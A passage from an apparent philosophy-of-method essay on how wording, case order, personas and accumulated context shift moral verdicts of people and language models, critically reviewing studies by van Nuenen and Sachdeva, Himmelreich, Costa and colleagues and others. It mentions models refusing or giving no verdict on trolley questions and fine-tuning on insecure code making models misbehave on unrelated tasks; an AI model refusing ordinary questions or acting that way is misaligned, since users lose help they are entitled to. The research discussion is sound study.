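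Nearly all of this gap came from 14 of the 47 people; the other 33 showed no order effect. Those 14 reported a probability 38 points lower on average when the orange card came last, and many of them ended up favouring Deck B, against the balance of the cards. In a version with more informative cards, 11 of 48 people behaved this way. Everyone had seen all four cards by the final report, so this is an ordering effect in Horne and Livengood's sense.

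The overreaction passed quickly. After two blue cards and then an orange one, reports were 9 points lower than after the same three cards in other orders. One more blue card brought them back to within a point. If moral deliberation were similar, an experimenter could mistake a brief reaction to the last consideration for a settled difference. Letting the deliberation run a little longer would expose the mistake.

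People who ignored order still departed from Bayes' rule in another way. Sarnoff also gave participants a stated probability and asked how one more card would change it. If a person's current belief sums up all the earlier cards, she should respond to the next card in the same way whether she formed that belief herself or was given it as a number. Participants responded differently in the two cases. Among those who ignored order, the final report after three blue cards and then an orange one was 13 points higher than the probability they gave when they started from a stated number equal to their own previous report and saw an orange card. Sarnoff suggests that they looked at the whole set of cards each time instead of just adjusting their last answer.

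People in general probably do worse than these figures. Sarnoff dropped participants who made obvious mistakes, such as updating in the wrong direction, in half or more of their decisions. The earlier cards also stayed on the screen, so participants didn't have to remember them. Moral considerations have no agreed likelihood ratios, which leaves more room for order to affect how much each one seems to weigh.

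### A rule for experimenters

The order of reasons may rightly change the endpoint of deliberation when it changes which reasons the deliberator ends up with. For example, the daughter may ask what her father is afraid of if she hears about his confidence first, but never ask if the order is different. Neither verdict is wrong given what she knew, but the run in which she never heard his answer needs correcting. Once she has heard every reason and can review them all, their order gives her no further reason to decide either way.

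To test whether the order made some runs miss a reason, an experimenter can ask each run to list the considerations behind its verdict, give it any it missed, and ask again. If the verdicts now agree, the order had that effect. However, the added considerations come last, and some of Sarnoff's participants would have overreacted to them just because of their position. It is safer to have every run reread the complete list before it answers, and to vary the order of the considerations independently in the first and second readings.

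A verdict that follows the order of the second reading suggests that the deliberator overreacted to whatever came last or became attached to whatever came first. A verdict that still follows the order of the first reading suggests that the deliberator settled on an answer early and did not really reconsider it. On the evidence view, both are faults. A constitutive theorist could defend the influence of the first reading in one situation, where an early consideration has changed what the daughter cares about, as reading the Stoics might. Rereading the list will not undo that change, because she now weighs every item by different values.

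## Rewording the opening question

Asking whether the daughter should "hide" the diagnosis, instead of "keep it to herself", makes the same silence sound more like deceit. Psychologists have tested such changes on people since the early 1980s. Researchers have recently tried them on language models too, along with larger ones, such as changing who tells the story or what form the answer must take.

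### Eleven edits to a Reddit post

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tried many of these changes on the same dilemmas. They gave each of their Reddit posts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with instructions for eleven different edits:

- Three surface edits removed a minor sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, such as the weather.
- Six persuasion edits added a sentence meant to shift the blame, for example "Most people I talked to say I overreacted".
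- Two viewpoint edits retold the whole post, either in the first person without Reddit's slang or in the third person, with the narrator as "the main person".

GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B then judged the results. Gemini did not judge them, because a model may favour its own text.

In a separate test, van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed only the format of the answer. One version asked for the explanation before the verdict instead of after it. Another moved the judging instructions into the system prompt. A third gave the model the bare post with no instructions at all, and a further model sorted the resulting advice into the five verdicts. The flip rates were:

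| Change | All four models | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| None (noise floor) | 8.3% | 3.9–13.4% |
| Surface edits | 7.5% | 7.1–8.2% |
| Persuasion edits | 10.8% | 10.0–12.1% |
| Viewpoint edits | 24.3% | 17.2–30.2% |
| Explanation before verdict | 22.8% | 13–30% |
| Instructions in system prompt | 22.5% | 11–39% |
| Free-form advice | 55% | 47–69% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits do no more than rerunning the post would, but their noise floor is too high for that comparison. It counts a post as unstable if any of three runs disagrees with the others, whereas a flip compares one new run with the most common verdict of three. Let $p$ be the probability that a model gives the less likely of two verdicts. Then

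$$P(\text{three runs disagree}) = 3p(1-p)$$

$$P(\text{new run differs from majority of three}) = p + (1-2p)(3p^2-2p^3)$$

At $p = 0.1$ these come to 27% and 12%. With two plausible verdicts, the lower figure is always between a third and two-thirds of the higher one, so if the floor is 8.3%, noise alone would produce a flip rate of only about 3–6%. Surface edits therefore probably had a small effect. For GPT-4.1, the effect appears even without the correction (7.3% against 3.9%). But these edits alter details of the story, so they are weak evidence about paraphrase.

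The viewpoint figure is far above any version of the floor, but the judging instructions changed along with the viewpoint. For the original posts, the instructions mentioned the Reddit forum and offered its acronyms as answers. For the retellings, they presented an "ethical dilemma" and offered labels such as "At_Fault". Nearly all posts on this forum are already in the first person, so the first-person edit hardly changes the viewpoint, yet it flipped 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person edit. Much of the effect may therefore come from losing the Reddit setting and its labels.

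The two reviewers agreed that the core conflict always survived the edits, but they agreed much less about unintended changes. Among the same 100 posts, one reviewer found unintended changes in 19 and the other in eight. They gave the same answer on only 75 posts, which means that they flagged just one post in common.

The answer-format figures come from a different mix of cases than the main data. More than half of the verdicts in the main data blamed the other party, and those verdicts are the least likely to flip. For the format tests, van Nuenen and Sachdeva drew equal numbers of posts from four verdicts, so close cases made up a larger share. With the main data's mix, the two structured changes would probably flip fewer than 23% of verdicts, which weakens their claim that format matters more than content.

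Free-form advice is also hard to sort. The model that sorted it agreed with one human rater on only 48% of responses and with another on 56%, while the two raters agreed with each other on 68%. Some of the 55% must therefore be sorting error. Agreement was much better on whether the advice blamed the narrator at all, and the shift on that question is hard to dismiss. In 775 flips, the advice cleared a narrator whom the structured prompt had blamed, and 100 did the reverse. Without instructions to judge, the models mostly offered sympathy and practical suggestions.

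### One sentence about a cup of tea

One post came from a man whose girlfriend gets severe anxiety after caffeine. She asked him to make her an Earl Grey, he asked whether she was sure, and she felt judged. Three of the four models found no one at fault, and the fourth blamed the girlfriend. A persuasion edit replaced his closing question, "Am I the asshole for questioning her decision??", with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Those three models switched to blaming him, and Claude's explanation described him as "paternalistic".

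Across all the posts, adding self-justifying sentences meant to help the narrator raised the share of verdicts that blamed the narrator alone by 1.9 percentage points. Adding reports that other people disapproved raised it by 4.3 points.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva call the two versions of the tea story factually identical. The events in the kitchen are the same, but only in the original does the man have doubts after upsetting her. That difference might be a clue to how he spoke to her, but it hardly seems enough to turn a blameless man into the only guilty party.

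Verdicts flipped especially often on posts like this one, where a model first found no one at fault. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva give the rate as 30.2% in one passage and 54.0% in another, and they don't explain the difference.

They also checked whether variation in a model's verdicts on the original post predicts flips after editing. They ran each model 15 times on each of 200 posts and computed the normalized entropy of its verdicts, which is 0 when every run agrees and 1 when the runs are spread evenly over all five verdicts. They report correlations between this measure and the flip rate of 0.37 to 0.71 in the abstract, depending on the model, but 0.23 to 0.49 in the results section.

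They do not explain the gap, but it probably comes from a precaution in the results section, where they computed entropy from runs 2–15 and counted flips against run 1. If the same runs supply both numbers, one odd run can raise the entropy and also become the reference verdict that later answers contradict, which inflates the correlation. The lower figures are therefore safer, and squaring them suggests that noise accounts for only 5–24% of the variation in flip rates between posts. The correlation was lowest for GPT-4.1, perhaps because its runs disagreed so rarely that there was little variation to correlate. All three of its runs matched on 96% of posts, but viewpoint edits still flipped 17% of its verdicts.

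### Reversing yes and no

Suppose you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. Do you leave the call to help? Do you stay on the call rather than help? Anyone who answers "no" to one question would seem committed to "yes" on the other. Both questions come from *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, a 404 Media article on experiments with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* that most of these models leaned towards "no" either way, so their advice depended on which option the question named.

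The models also preferred inaction to action more strongly than people did. To separate this preference from the lean towards "no", an experimenter has to ask the question both ways. Let $y_1$ be the share of "yes" answers to "Do you leave?" and $y_2$ the share for "Do you stay?" If the lean lowers both shares by the same amount $b$, and $s$ is the underlying support for leaving, then

$$s = \frac{y_1 + 1 - y_2}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{1 - y_1 - y_2}{2}$$

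For example, if $y_1 = 20\%$ and $y_2 = 40\%$, support for leaving is 40% and the lean is 20 points. Someone who asked only one of the questions would report support of 20% or 60%.

PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* notes that people in the same experiments did not show the lean towards "no". The lean probably comes from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. The chat version of Llama 3.1 had it, but the version without that training did not. Neither did Centaur, a model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments.

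Answering "no" twice can be consistent. If "should" means "must", the daughter can deny both that she should keep quiet and that she should tell her brother, because she may be free to do either. But people apparently took each pair as two ways of asking about one choice, and a model that advises people ought to interpret the question as they do.

The meaning of "should" also complicates a result about the trolley problem. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, asked GPT-4o "Should I pull the lever?" and got "yes" in 14 of 100 runs. When he asked "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?", he got "yes" in 99. He treats the two questions as equivalent, but they differ slightly, because people may do many things they have no duty to do.

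That difference doesn't explain the result. Only 17 of the first 100 answers were "no". In 69, the model refused or gave no clear answer, so the wording mainly affected whether it gave a verdict. Himmelreich thinks that a request for personal advice triggers the model's safety training. This can't be the whole explanation, because he also got 100 "yes" answers when he kept the advisory question but described the case in full instead of referring to it by name.

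His results also differed between dates. The original question got "yes" in 30% of runs on 5 March 2026 and 14% nine days later, although the model version was officially the same. Someone who tests one wording this week and another next week could mistake such a drift for a framing effect.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgments were highly sensitive to changes as small as changing the answer labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They argue that some earlier conclusions about the morals of language models therefore don't hold.

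### Lives saved and lives lost

Most research on how wording affects people's moral judgments concerns valence, which is whether a description mentions the good or bad side of an outcome. In Tversky and Kahneman's original disease problem, 72% of people favoured a programme that would save 200 of 600 lives for certain. Only 22% favoured it when the description said that 400 people would die.

*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments from 109 articles, with 49,564 participants. When different people saw the two wordings, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. But published studies clustered close to the threshold for statistical significance, and small studies with weak effects were scarce, which suggests that many such studies were never published. Adding 93 hypothetical missing results to correct for this lowered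 the average to 0.22.

When a choice splits people about evenly overall, an effect of 0.50 standard deviations means that roughly 60% choose an option under one wording and 40% under the other. The corrected figure of 0.22 means about 54% and 46%. On the evidence view, the first gap, of 20 points, implies that at least 10% of the verdicts are wrong, and the second, of nine points, implies at least 4%. The gap among Schwitzgebel and Cushman's philosophers was 47 points, well above either average.

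About 85% of the pooled estimates came from the disease problem or a variant of it. The average therefore mainly describes how people gamble with lives and may be a poor guide to secrets, promises or family quarrels. McDonald and colleagues found an effect of 0.43 in scenarios where nobody's life was at risk, which is not clearly different from the 0.51 for the rest. However, the 0.43 comes from only 25 estimates and is not corrected for missing studies.

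Philosophers disagree about whether framing effects undermine moral beliefs. Joshua May argues that they do not, because framing changes only a minority of judgments, and those only slightly. In *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* (2019), McDonald, Yin, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues reply that May's estimates are wrong and that framing would be a problem for moral beliefs even if they were right.

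Part of the dispute about estimates is that the 2021 meta-analysis objects to Demaree-Cotton's inference that about 80% of the intuitions in question don't change with the wording. As with case order, a gap of 20 points between two groups shows only the minimum share of people affected. The wording might have moved 30% of people one way and 10% the other, leaving 60% where they were. To find out, researchers have to give the same people both wordings and compare how often their answers change with how often answers change when the same wording is repeated. Only 19 of the 109 articles reported experiments that gave people both wordings.

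McDonald and colleagues argue in the meta-analysis that how much unreliability from framing is acceptable depends on what is at stake. A small chance of error may not matter in a questionnaire, but it might in a judgment that could split a family. That seems right, though it supports checking important judgments more than distrusting intuition in general. The critics' corrected average effect size of 0.22 is fairly favorable to May's position.

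### When two wordings ask the same thing

A doctor who says that 85% of patients survive a treatment states the same fact as one who says that 15% die. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that responding differently to the two wordings is irrational only if they are also information equivalent, meaning that a listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. Patients may reasonably suspect that the doctor who mentions survival is recommending the treatment.

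The daughter can make the same inference. Suppose relatives who think her silence would be wrong call it "hiding" 60% of the time, while those who think it would be fine do so 20% of the time. When an aunt uses the word, the odds that she disapproves triple. If the daughter trusts her aunt's judgment, the word gives her some evidence that silence would be wrong.

An experimenter can remove this leak by announcing that a coin toss chose the wording. If the verdict still depends on the wording, leaked information is not the reason. An idealization procedure with full information ought to remove the leak too, because a hint about what the aunt thinks adds little once the daughter knows everything her aunt knows and has heard her reasons. So leakage may excuse this dependence on wording in survey participants, but not in someone who has finished a long and well-informed deliberation.

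McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, add a defence that still holds when people have full information. The usual argument for invariance assumes that a rational person ranks every pair of options, but her values may not be precise enough for that. In a version of their example, a daughter thinks that one unit of her father's trust is worth somewhere between two and three units of her brother's time with him. She would refuse to give up one unit of trust for one unit of time, but would accept four. At two and a half, her values don't determine whether she should accept. If she accepts that trade under one wording and refuses it under another, neither choice goes against anything she values. As with the choice between law and philosophy, the options need not be exactly tied.

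A person can also hold two values without any rule for settling conflicts between them, like Sartre's student, who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and staying with his mother. Different wordings might then draw attention to different values. A constitutive theorist can readily accept this, but an evidence theorist can accept it only if the moral truth leaves the choice open.

McKenzie and colleagues also report that participants often see nothing unreasonable in responding differently to two wordings, and that arguments for and against invariance hardly change their minds. If a person's own attitudes determine what the procedure should ignore, these findings are a reason not to impose invariance on participants.

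These considerations bear differently on the changes that researchers have tested:

| Change | What may differ besides the words | Case for invariance |
|---|---|---|
| Answer labels, place of the instructions | Nothing about the dilemma | Very strong |
| Paraphrase | Connotations of particular words | Strong, if every fact survives |
| Valence, reversed yes-or-no question | Hints about what the speaker favours, the sense of "should" | Fairly strong, and stronger with full information |
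| Viewpoint | Who vouches for the facts, how close the reader feels to each person | Moderate |
| Explanation first | How much reasoning comes before the verdict | Weak |
| Free-form advice | The task itself | Very weak |

A change of viewpoint is a middle case because a man describing his own quarrel has a motive to leave things out that a neutral narrator lacks, so a careful judge might discount his version. That reason disappears once the facts are settled, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva concede that a retelling can also subtly change how deliberate an act seems or how distant the people seem from one another. They add that some of their results may be peculiar to the forum, where narrators expect strangers to judge them and so confess or defend themselves.

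Asking for the explanation first lets the model reason before it commits to a verdict, and any difference this makes should be welcome in a procedure meant to capture the results of reflection. "Flip" is probably the wrong word for changes in free-form advice, since telling the man to apologize to his girlfriend does not contradict a verdict that no one was at fault.

Current models do not reliably give more stable verdicts when there is a stronger reason for the verdict to stay the same. Moving the instructions to the system prompt adds no information about the quarrel, yet it flipped 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts, though the instructions also became slightly shorter. The large swings that Libert and colleagues found also came from faithful paraphrases, and some occurred in models considerably newer than GPT-4.1.

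### Whether more thought helps

If a wording works by prompting a quick first reaction, slower deliberation might weaken its effect. Martiny-Huenger, Bieleke and colleagues tested this in three small studies with 175 participants in total (*Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses*, 2020). Participants repeatedly chose between a sure but small share of some land and a gamble on a larger share, and their pay depended on the land they ended up with. Half of the choices were worded as losing land and half as gaining it. Some participants memorized the plan "If I have to make a decision, then I will think carefully", while others memorized a plan to answer fast and spontaneously or had no plan.

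People gambled more when the options were described as losses than when they were described as gains (58% against 41% of the time in the first study). In all three studies, this gap was smaller among people who planned to think carefully. Yet these people got no better at picking the option with the higher expected value, meaning its average payoff over many tries. In the terms used for moral deliberation, careful thought improved invariance but not responsiveness. Martiny-Huenger and colleagues suggest that deliberation mainly delays the answer, so the first impulse fades and people may choose the alternative, whether or not it is better.

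This appears to conflict with Schwitzgebel and Cushman's finding that a forced delay did not reduce framing effects in philosophers. However, the tasks were very different. The land experiment gave each person 54 or 78 choices, with both wordings mixed together and money at stake, while the philosophers answered two problems about hypothetical deaths. Part of the difference between groups in the land experiment may also come from the people who planned to answer spontaneously, since haste could have increased their framing effect. In the second study, those who planned to think carefully took no longer on average than those with no plan, so it is unclear what the plan changed. Martiny-Huenger and colleagues note that extra thought reduced the effect in some earlier experiments and increased it in others.

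Results for reasoning models, which write out a long deliberation before they answer, are similarly mixed. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared two of them with versions of the same models that answer directly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same verdict in all three structured formats on 69% of posts with extended thinking and 68% without it. For DeepSeek the figures were 61% and 59%. The reasoning models Himmelreich tested answered consistently across all his wordings of the lever case. But on the footbridge case, where the user would have to push someone to his death, OpenAI's o3-mini answered "yes" in 2% of runs when Himmelreich named the dilemma and 71% when he described it. Most of its other answers to the named version were refusals.

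The extra reasoning may help so little partly because it often starts from a verdict. In 58% of the reasoning that van Nuenen and Sachdeva examined, the model took a side within the first third of its analysis, before properly considering both parties. If the wording swayed that early choice, the model may use the hundreds of words that follow only to defend it.

Giving the deliberator both wordings may work better. After Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants had answered a problem in one wording, the opposite wording influenced their next answer less. A procedure could likewise have the daughter consider whether she should "keep the diagnosis to herself", whether she should "hide" it, and which description is fairer. She might say that "hide" is unfair because her father asked for her silence. Her choice of word would then depend on a reason, which an experimenter could check by removing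 the father's request from the story.

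## Changing the persona or background assumptions

If the daughter's dilemma opens with the instruction "You are a hospital doctor", the verdict may well change. Whether that is a fault depends on what the instruction changed. Experimenters use "persona" and "background" for at least three things:

- A different person: someone with other values considers the same case, for example a monk instead of a gambler.
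- A different mood or setting: the same person considers it while tired, frightened or fresh from a political book.
- An assigned role: a model receives an instruction to answer as a doctor or a monk would.

In the notation $E = F(v, f, o, w, r)$, a different person changes the starting values $v$, while a passing mood changes only the incidental influences $r$. An assigned role can change the question, since the model may be working out what some character would say. Most experiments on language models assign roles, and readers can easily mistake their results for evidence about people with different values.

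### A hundred characters and a moral questionnaire

In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) gave 15 models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which psychologists use to study what people base their moral judgments on. Half of its 30 items ask how relevant a consideration is to right and wrong, and the other half ask how much the respondent agrees with a statement, such as "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn". Every answer is a rating from 0 to 5.

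Each model answered every item ten times as each of 100 characters, for a total of 30,000 answers per model. One character was a senior tour guide specializing in Himalayan flora. The models received one item at a time, so item order could not affect the ratings.

For character $p$ and item $q$, let $\mu_{pq}$ be the average of the ten ratings and $\sigma_{pq}$ their standard deviation. Robustness $R$ is the inverse of the average spread within a character:

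$$R = \frac{1}{\bar\sigma}, \qquad \bar\sigma = \frac{1}{100 \times 30}\sum_{p}\sum_{q}\sigma_{pq}$$

Susceptibility $S$ is the spread between the characters' average ratings, computed for each item and then averaged over items:

$$S = \frac{1}{30}\sum_{q}\tau_q, \qquad \tau_q = \sqrt{\frac{1}{100}\sum_{p}\left(\mu_{pq}-\bar\mu_q\right)^2}$$

where $\bar\mu_q$ is the average over all the characters. The name "robustness" can mislead, because $R$ measures only how closely reruns agree while the character stays the same. It is a noise floor turned upside down. A model with a very high $R$ may still give completely different answers as a monk and as a gambler, and $S$ is the measure that would show it.

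| Model | $R$ | Spread within a character ($\bar\sigma$) | Spread between characters ($S$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 107.7 | 0.009 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 12.9 | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 3.3 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 | 0.31 | 0.70 |

When one rating in ten differs from the others by one point, the standard deviation is 0.32. DeepSeek V3's ratings varied about as much as if this had happened on every item. Claude Sonnet 4.5's varied as much as if it had happened on only 3% of items.

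Across the 15 models, robustness (how steady a model's ratings are under reruns) varied 33-fold, while susceptibility (how far a change of character moves them) varied only 1.6-fold. The correlation between the two was about −0.03, so a model's robustness does not predict its susceptibility. For every model, the spread between characters was at least twice the spread between reruns. Averaged over the models, one character raised the ratings on purity items from 1.95 (with no character assigned) to 4.40, while another lowered them to 1.02.

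The 33-fold figure depends on the temperature, which Costa and colleagues set at 0.1. For five OpenAI models, they also computed both measures at other temperatures from the probabilities of the first token. Robustness fell steeply as the temperature rose, while susceptibility changed much less. The models ranked in the same order on robustness at every temperature, but the gaps between them were wider at lower temperatures. At 0.1, nearly all the remaining variation comes from cases where a model's top answers are almost equally probable.

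A different limitation of susceptibility is that it ignores the direction of change. A model that gave each character an arbitrary set of ratings and stuck to them would score high on both measures. To be responsive, a model must change its answers in the way we would expect from the character's values, and models sometimes fail to do this.

Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, had seven open-weight models answer a 62-statement political test in the role of 200,000 characters. Adding an explicitly right-wing and authoritarian cue to the character descriptions moved all seven models in the intended direction. But a left-wing and libertarian cue moved three of the four smallest models to the right on economic questions. The largest models moved as intended, and their answers also varied more widely across the political map without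 an added cue.

### Whether training explains the pattern

Costa and colleagues attribute robustness mainly to post-training, the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They infer this because a model's family, such as Claude or Llama, accounts for 96% of the variation in robustness on a logarithmic scale. Susceptibility varies little and shows no clear family pattern, so they attribute it mainly to pre-training, when models learn to predict enormous amounts of text that is similar across companies.

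Neither inference is secure. Models in one family usually share much of their pre-training as well as their post-training, so a family effect could come from either. Family still accounts for 54% of the variation in susceptibility. If the 15 models were sorted into six families at random, family would account for about 36% on average, so the 54% could be chance. But 15 models are too few to rule out a sizeable family effect.

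A better test changes one model's later training but not its pre-training. Costa and Vicente (2026) did this with four models in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned (trained further) one copy of each on code with security flaws, which is known to make models behave badly on unrelated tasks, and another on secure code. They then repeated the questionnaire with the same 100 characters.

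Training on insecure code raised susceptibility by 37–112%, an average of 70%. The average increase is larger than the 57% gap between the most and least susceptible of the original 15 models. Robustness fell by 75% on average, and even training on secure code lowered it by 60%. These results fit the claim that later training shapes robustness but count against the claim that pre-training determines susceptibility.

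Training on insecure code is a drastic intervention, though. When Costa and Vicente trained two models more gently on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, susceptibility rose by only 4–16%. The post-training that companies normally do might leave susceptibility roughly where it was after pre-training.

High susceptibility does not necessarily mean that a model portrays people well. In the same experiment, GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 73% of its ratings after fine-tuning on insecure code, up from 19% before. Extreme ratings push the characters' averages apart, so $S$ rises even as the portrayals become cruder.

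### Changing the background without assigning a character

A model's background can also change while it does other work. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their view on a question, gave them a task, and then asked again with the text of the task still in the context (the text a model can draw on when it answers). They deliberately assigned no characters. In some tasks, the model argued with another model for up to ten rounds about a moral dilemma or a request that might be unsafe. In others, it read up to 80,000 words by a political or historical figure, or researched the figure on the web.

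Debate changed 54.7% of GPT-5's stated views and 24.9% of Claude 4 Sonnet's. When the other model tried to persuade GPT-5 by supplying information, 72.7% changed. Reading changed between 6.7% (GPT-OSS-120B) and 27.2% (Grok 4) of answers to political survey questions, and web research changed between 1.7% and 10.8%. These figures include any answers that would have changed if the models had simply been asked again, so the smallest may be mostly noise. The debate figures are probably higher than they would be for typical questions, because Geng and colleagues chose safety requests on which the two models initially disagreed.

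A model can reasonably change its view after reading a good argument. To test whether relevant content caused the changes, Geng and colleagues blanked out the sentences most similar to each survey topic and repeated the reading task with two models. Even with 200 sentences blanked out, conservative texts changed Grok 4's answers in 90% of a small set of cases, the same rate as with the complete texts. The relevant sentences alone did not reliably produce the full effect.

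This suggests that the general tone of a text can shift a model's views, as a mood might. But the 200 removed sentences are a small part of a long book, and they were chosen for their resemblance to the topic. A general argument about tradition or liberty could have remained and given the model a reason to change its mind about gun control. A cleaner test would give a fresh copy of the model a neutral summary of the book's arguments. If its answers moved much less than those of the copy that had read the book, tone would be the more likely explanation.

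In an idealization procedure, this problem extends beyond the starting conditions. A model that reads and argues for hundreds of steps builds up a background as it goes, and fixing the opening instructions does not fix that background. An experimenter who compares only the model's stated views may also miss some of the change. In the debates, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its choice of action in 40% of cases and its stated view in 24.9%.

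### Different people, different endpoints

An idealization of a person should depend on who that person is. If a procedure brings everyone to the same endpoint, either people have converged, as the evidence view predicts for moral questions, or the procedure has replaced their values.

If a monk and a gambler reach the same conclusions after deliberating, that alone doesn't show whether they converged or the procedure replaced them with different people, but the steps they took might. If they converged, they should have taken different routes, each giving up things he cared about for reasons he can state. If their reasoning already matches after the first step, the procedure has probably replaced them both. Another test is to ask about something on which nobody expects them to agree, such as how each man should spend a free year. If the procedure has both spend it in the same monastery, it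 is no longer idealizing the gambler.

But not every difference between people should matter to every question. If the daughter teaches chemistry in one version and physics in the other, her verdict about the secret should stay the same. If she has resolved never again to hide anything from her brother, it may well change. These two edits are similar in size, and together they test both invariance and responsiveness. A set of 100 job descriptions cannot do this. A line about Himalayan flora gives almost no information about what the guide values, so the model has to fill in the rest from what it has learned about people who do such work.

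### Moods and settings

Invariance to mood and setting is far easier to defend. The daughter's poor night's sleep is no evidence about what she owes her brother, so it should not count on the evidence view. It doesn't change her values either, and most people would disown a verdict they could trace to tiredness. A constitutive theorist therefore also has a reason to leave it out. On the decision-rule view, runs in different moods belong in the same sample, and the reported spread should not depend on whether she happened to be in a bad mood.

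There are exceptions. Suppose she feels uneasy when her father asks for secrecy because she half-remembers that he once hid an illness until it was almost too late to treat. A procedure that only calmed her down would lose this important information, so it should identify the memory and give it to the calm version of her as well. If the two versions then agree, their disagreement came from the memory, and the mood was only how she first became aware of it.

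Moods are also hard to separate from character. Someone who has been melancholy for thirty years may regard her melancholy as part of how she sees the world, and if an experimenter cheered her up before asking what she values, the answers would come from an idealized version of someone else. I doubt that any general rule separates mood from character. How long the mood has lasted and whether she identifies with it both seem relevant, and an experimenter should decide whether to treat it as part of her character before looking at the verdicts.

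### Assigned roles

The philosopher G. A. Cohen's first published paper, "Beliefs and Roles" (1966), distinguishes occupying a social role from playing one. Someone who occupies a role has the rights and duties that come with it, while someone who plays a role may only be pretending. An asylum inmate who plays a general, for example, does not occupy that role. Michael Rosen discusses the paper in his appreciation *Jerry Cohen*.

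If the daughter is a doctor on her father's ward, her role gives her a duty of confidentiality, which is morally relevant and may rightly change the verdict. A model told to play a doctor has no patient and acquires no such duty. A model that a hospital uses to advise patients is a less clear case, since it may be subject to some of the same rules as the staff.

Cohen's main claim was that nobody can believe something merely "as a father" or "as a Catholic". A person either believes it or doesn't, and the role may help explain how the belief arose but cannot justify it. If Cohen is right, "as a doctor, tell him; as a monk, keep quiet" is a pair of reports about what two characters would say, and not yet an endpoint.

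How an assigned role should affect the answer depends on what the experimenter asks. If the question is what a doctor would advise, the answer should follow the role, and a model that gives the same advice as a doctor and as a monk might just be imitating them poorly. If the question is what the daughter should do, the role should make no difference except by bringing up relevant facts. One way to keep that benefit is to have the model list considerations in several roles, then drop the roles and judge the combined list.

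A model still has a character after the experimenter drops the role. Costa and Vicente discuss a theory that models learn to simulate many characters in pre-training, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. On this theory, a model that is no longer told to play a doctor goes back to playing the assistant. Anyone who wants to idealize "the model's own values" has to say whether they mean the assistant's.

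### Oxford, Harvard and the separated twins

Letting the endpoint depend on a person's values is less comfortable once she learns where they came from. In his lecture *Paradoxes of Conviction*, Cohen imagines identical twins raised apart, one as a devout Presbyterian and the other as a devout Catholic. When they meet, neither has an argument that the other hasn't heard. Each realizes that she would almost certainly hold her sister's faith if they had swapped homes, and Cohen thinks this should make it harder for both to go on believing as they do.

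G. A. Cohen's best-known example comes from his own life. In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study in philosophy. He later noticed that people who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, between statements that are true by virtue of meaning ("all bachelors are unmarried") and those whose truth depends on how the world is. People who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. He apparently accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, which is no reason to think it is sound.

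Cohen turns the worry into an argument:

1. It is irrational to believe one thing rather than another when you know you lack good reason to.
2. You lack good reason if you cannot justifiably think your grounds are better than those other people have for the rival view.
3. With many inherited beliefs, people can see that upbringing explains why they hold their view rather than the rival one, and better grounds do not.
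4. So those beliefs are irrational.

He finds the conclusion hard to accept and isn't sure the argument is sound, but thinks it is difficult to see where it goes wrong. The argument doesn't undermine every inherited belief. A person whose parents taught her that the earth is round can point to overwhelming evidence, so she need not worry that other parents would have taught her it was flat.

The philosopher Brian Barry described two people who see the same play and weigh its merits differently, apparently without either being irrational. Cohen replies that they can comfortably go on disagreeing if each trusts his own judgment more than the other's, but he finds it peculiar for them to persist if both attribute the difference to background alone.

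Running one model with two backgrounds comes close to the case of the twins. Both runs have the same abilities and can be given the same arguments, so if their answers about the daughter's secret differ, the assigned background probably explains the difference.

### Replies to Cohen

White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, starts from the point that explaining a belief need not discredit it. For example, he believes that his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the child's name is Owen, and this memory is also his evidence. In harder cases, he argues that any threat from an irrelevant influence comes from something else, such as disagreement. On this view, Cohen, who studied at Oxford and accepts the analytic/synthetic distinction, should be bothered that capable philosophers at Harvard reject it, but how he came to study at Oxford gives him no further reason for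 doubt.

Vavova (2016) argues in *Irrelevant Influences* that disagreement and irrelevant influence are two different kinds of evidence that one has made a mistake. If a dictator had brainwashed everyone into the same belief, nobody would disagree, but learning about the brainwashing should still shake a person's confidence in that belief.

Her main example is an experiment in which people read data on pet therapy and become convinced that it works. The researchers then reveal that half the participants first saw hidden images designed to make them misread the data, but refuse to say which half. A participant can't argue that she must be in the half that didn't see the images because pet therapy works, since that argument relies on the belief in question. She has a 50% chance of having misread the data, so she should be less confident.

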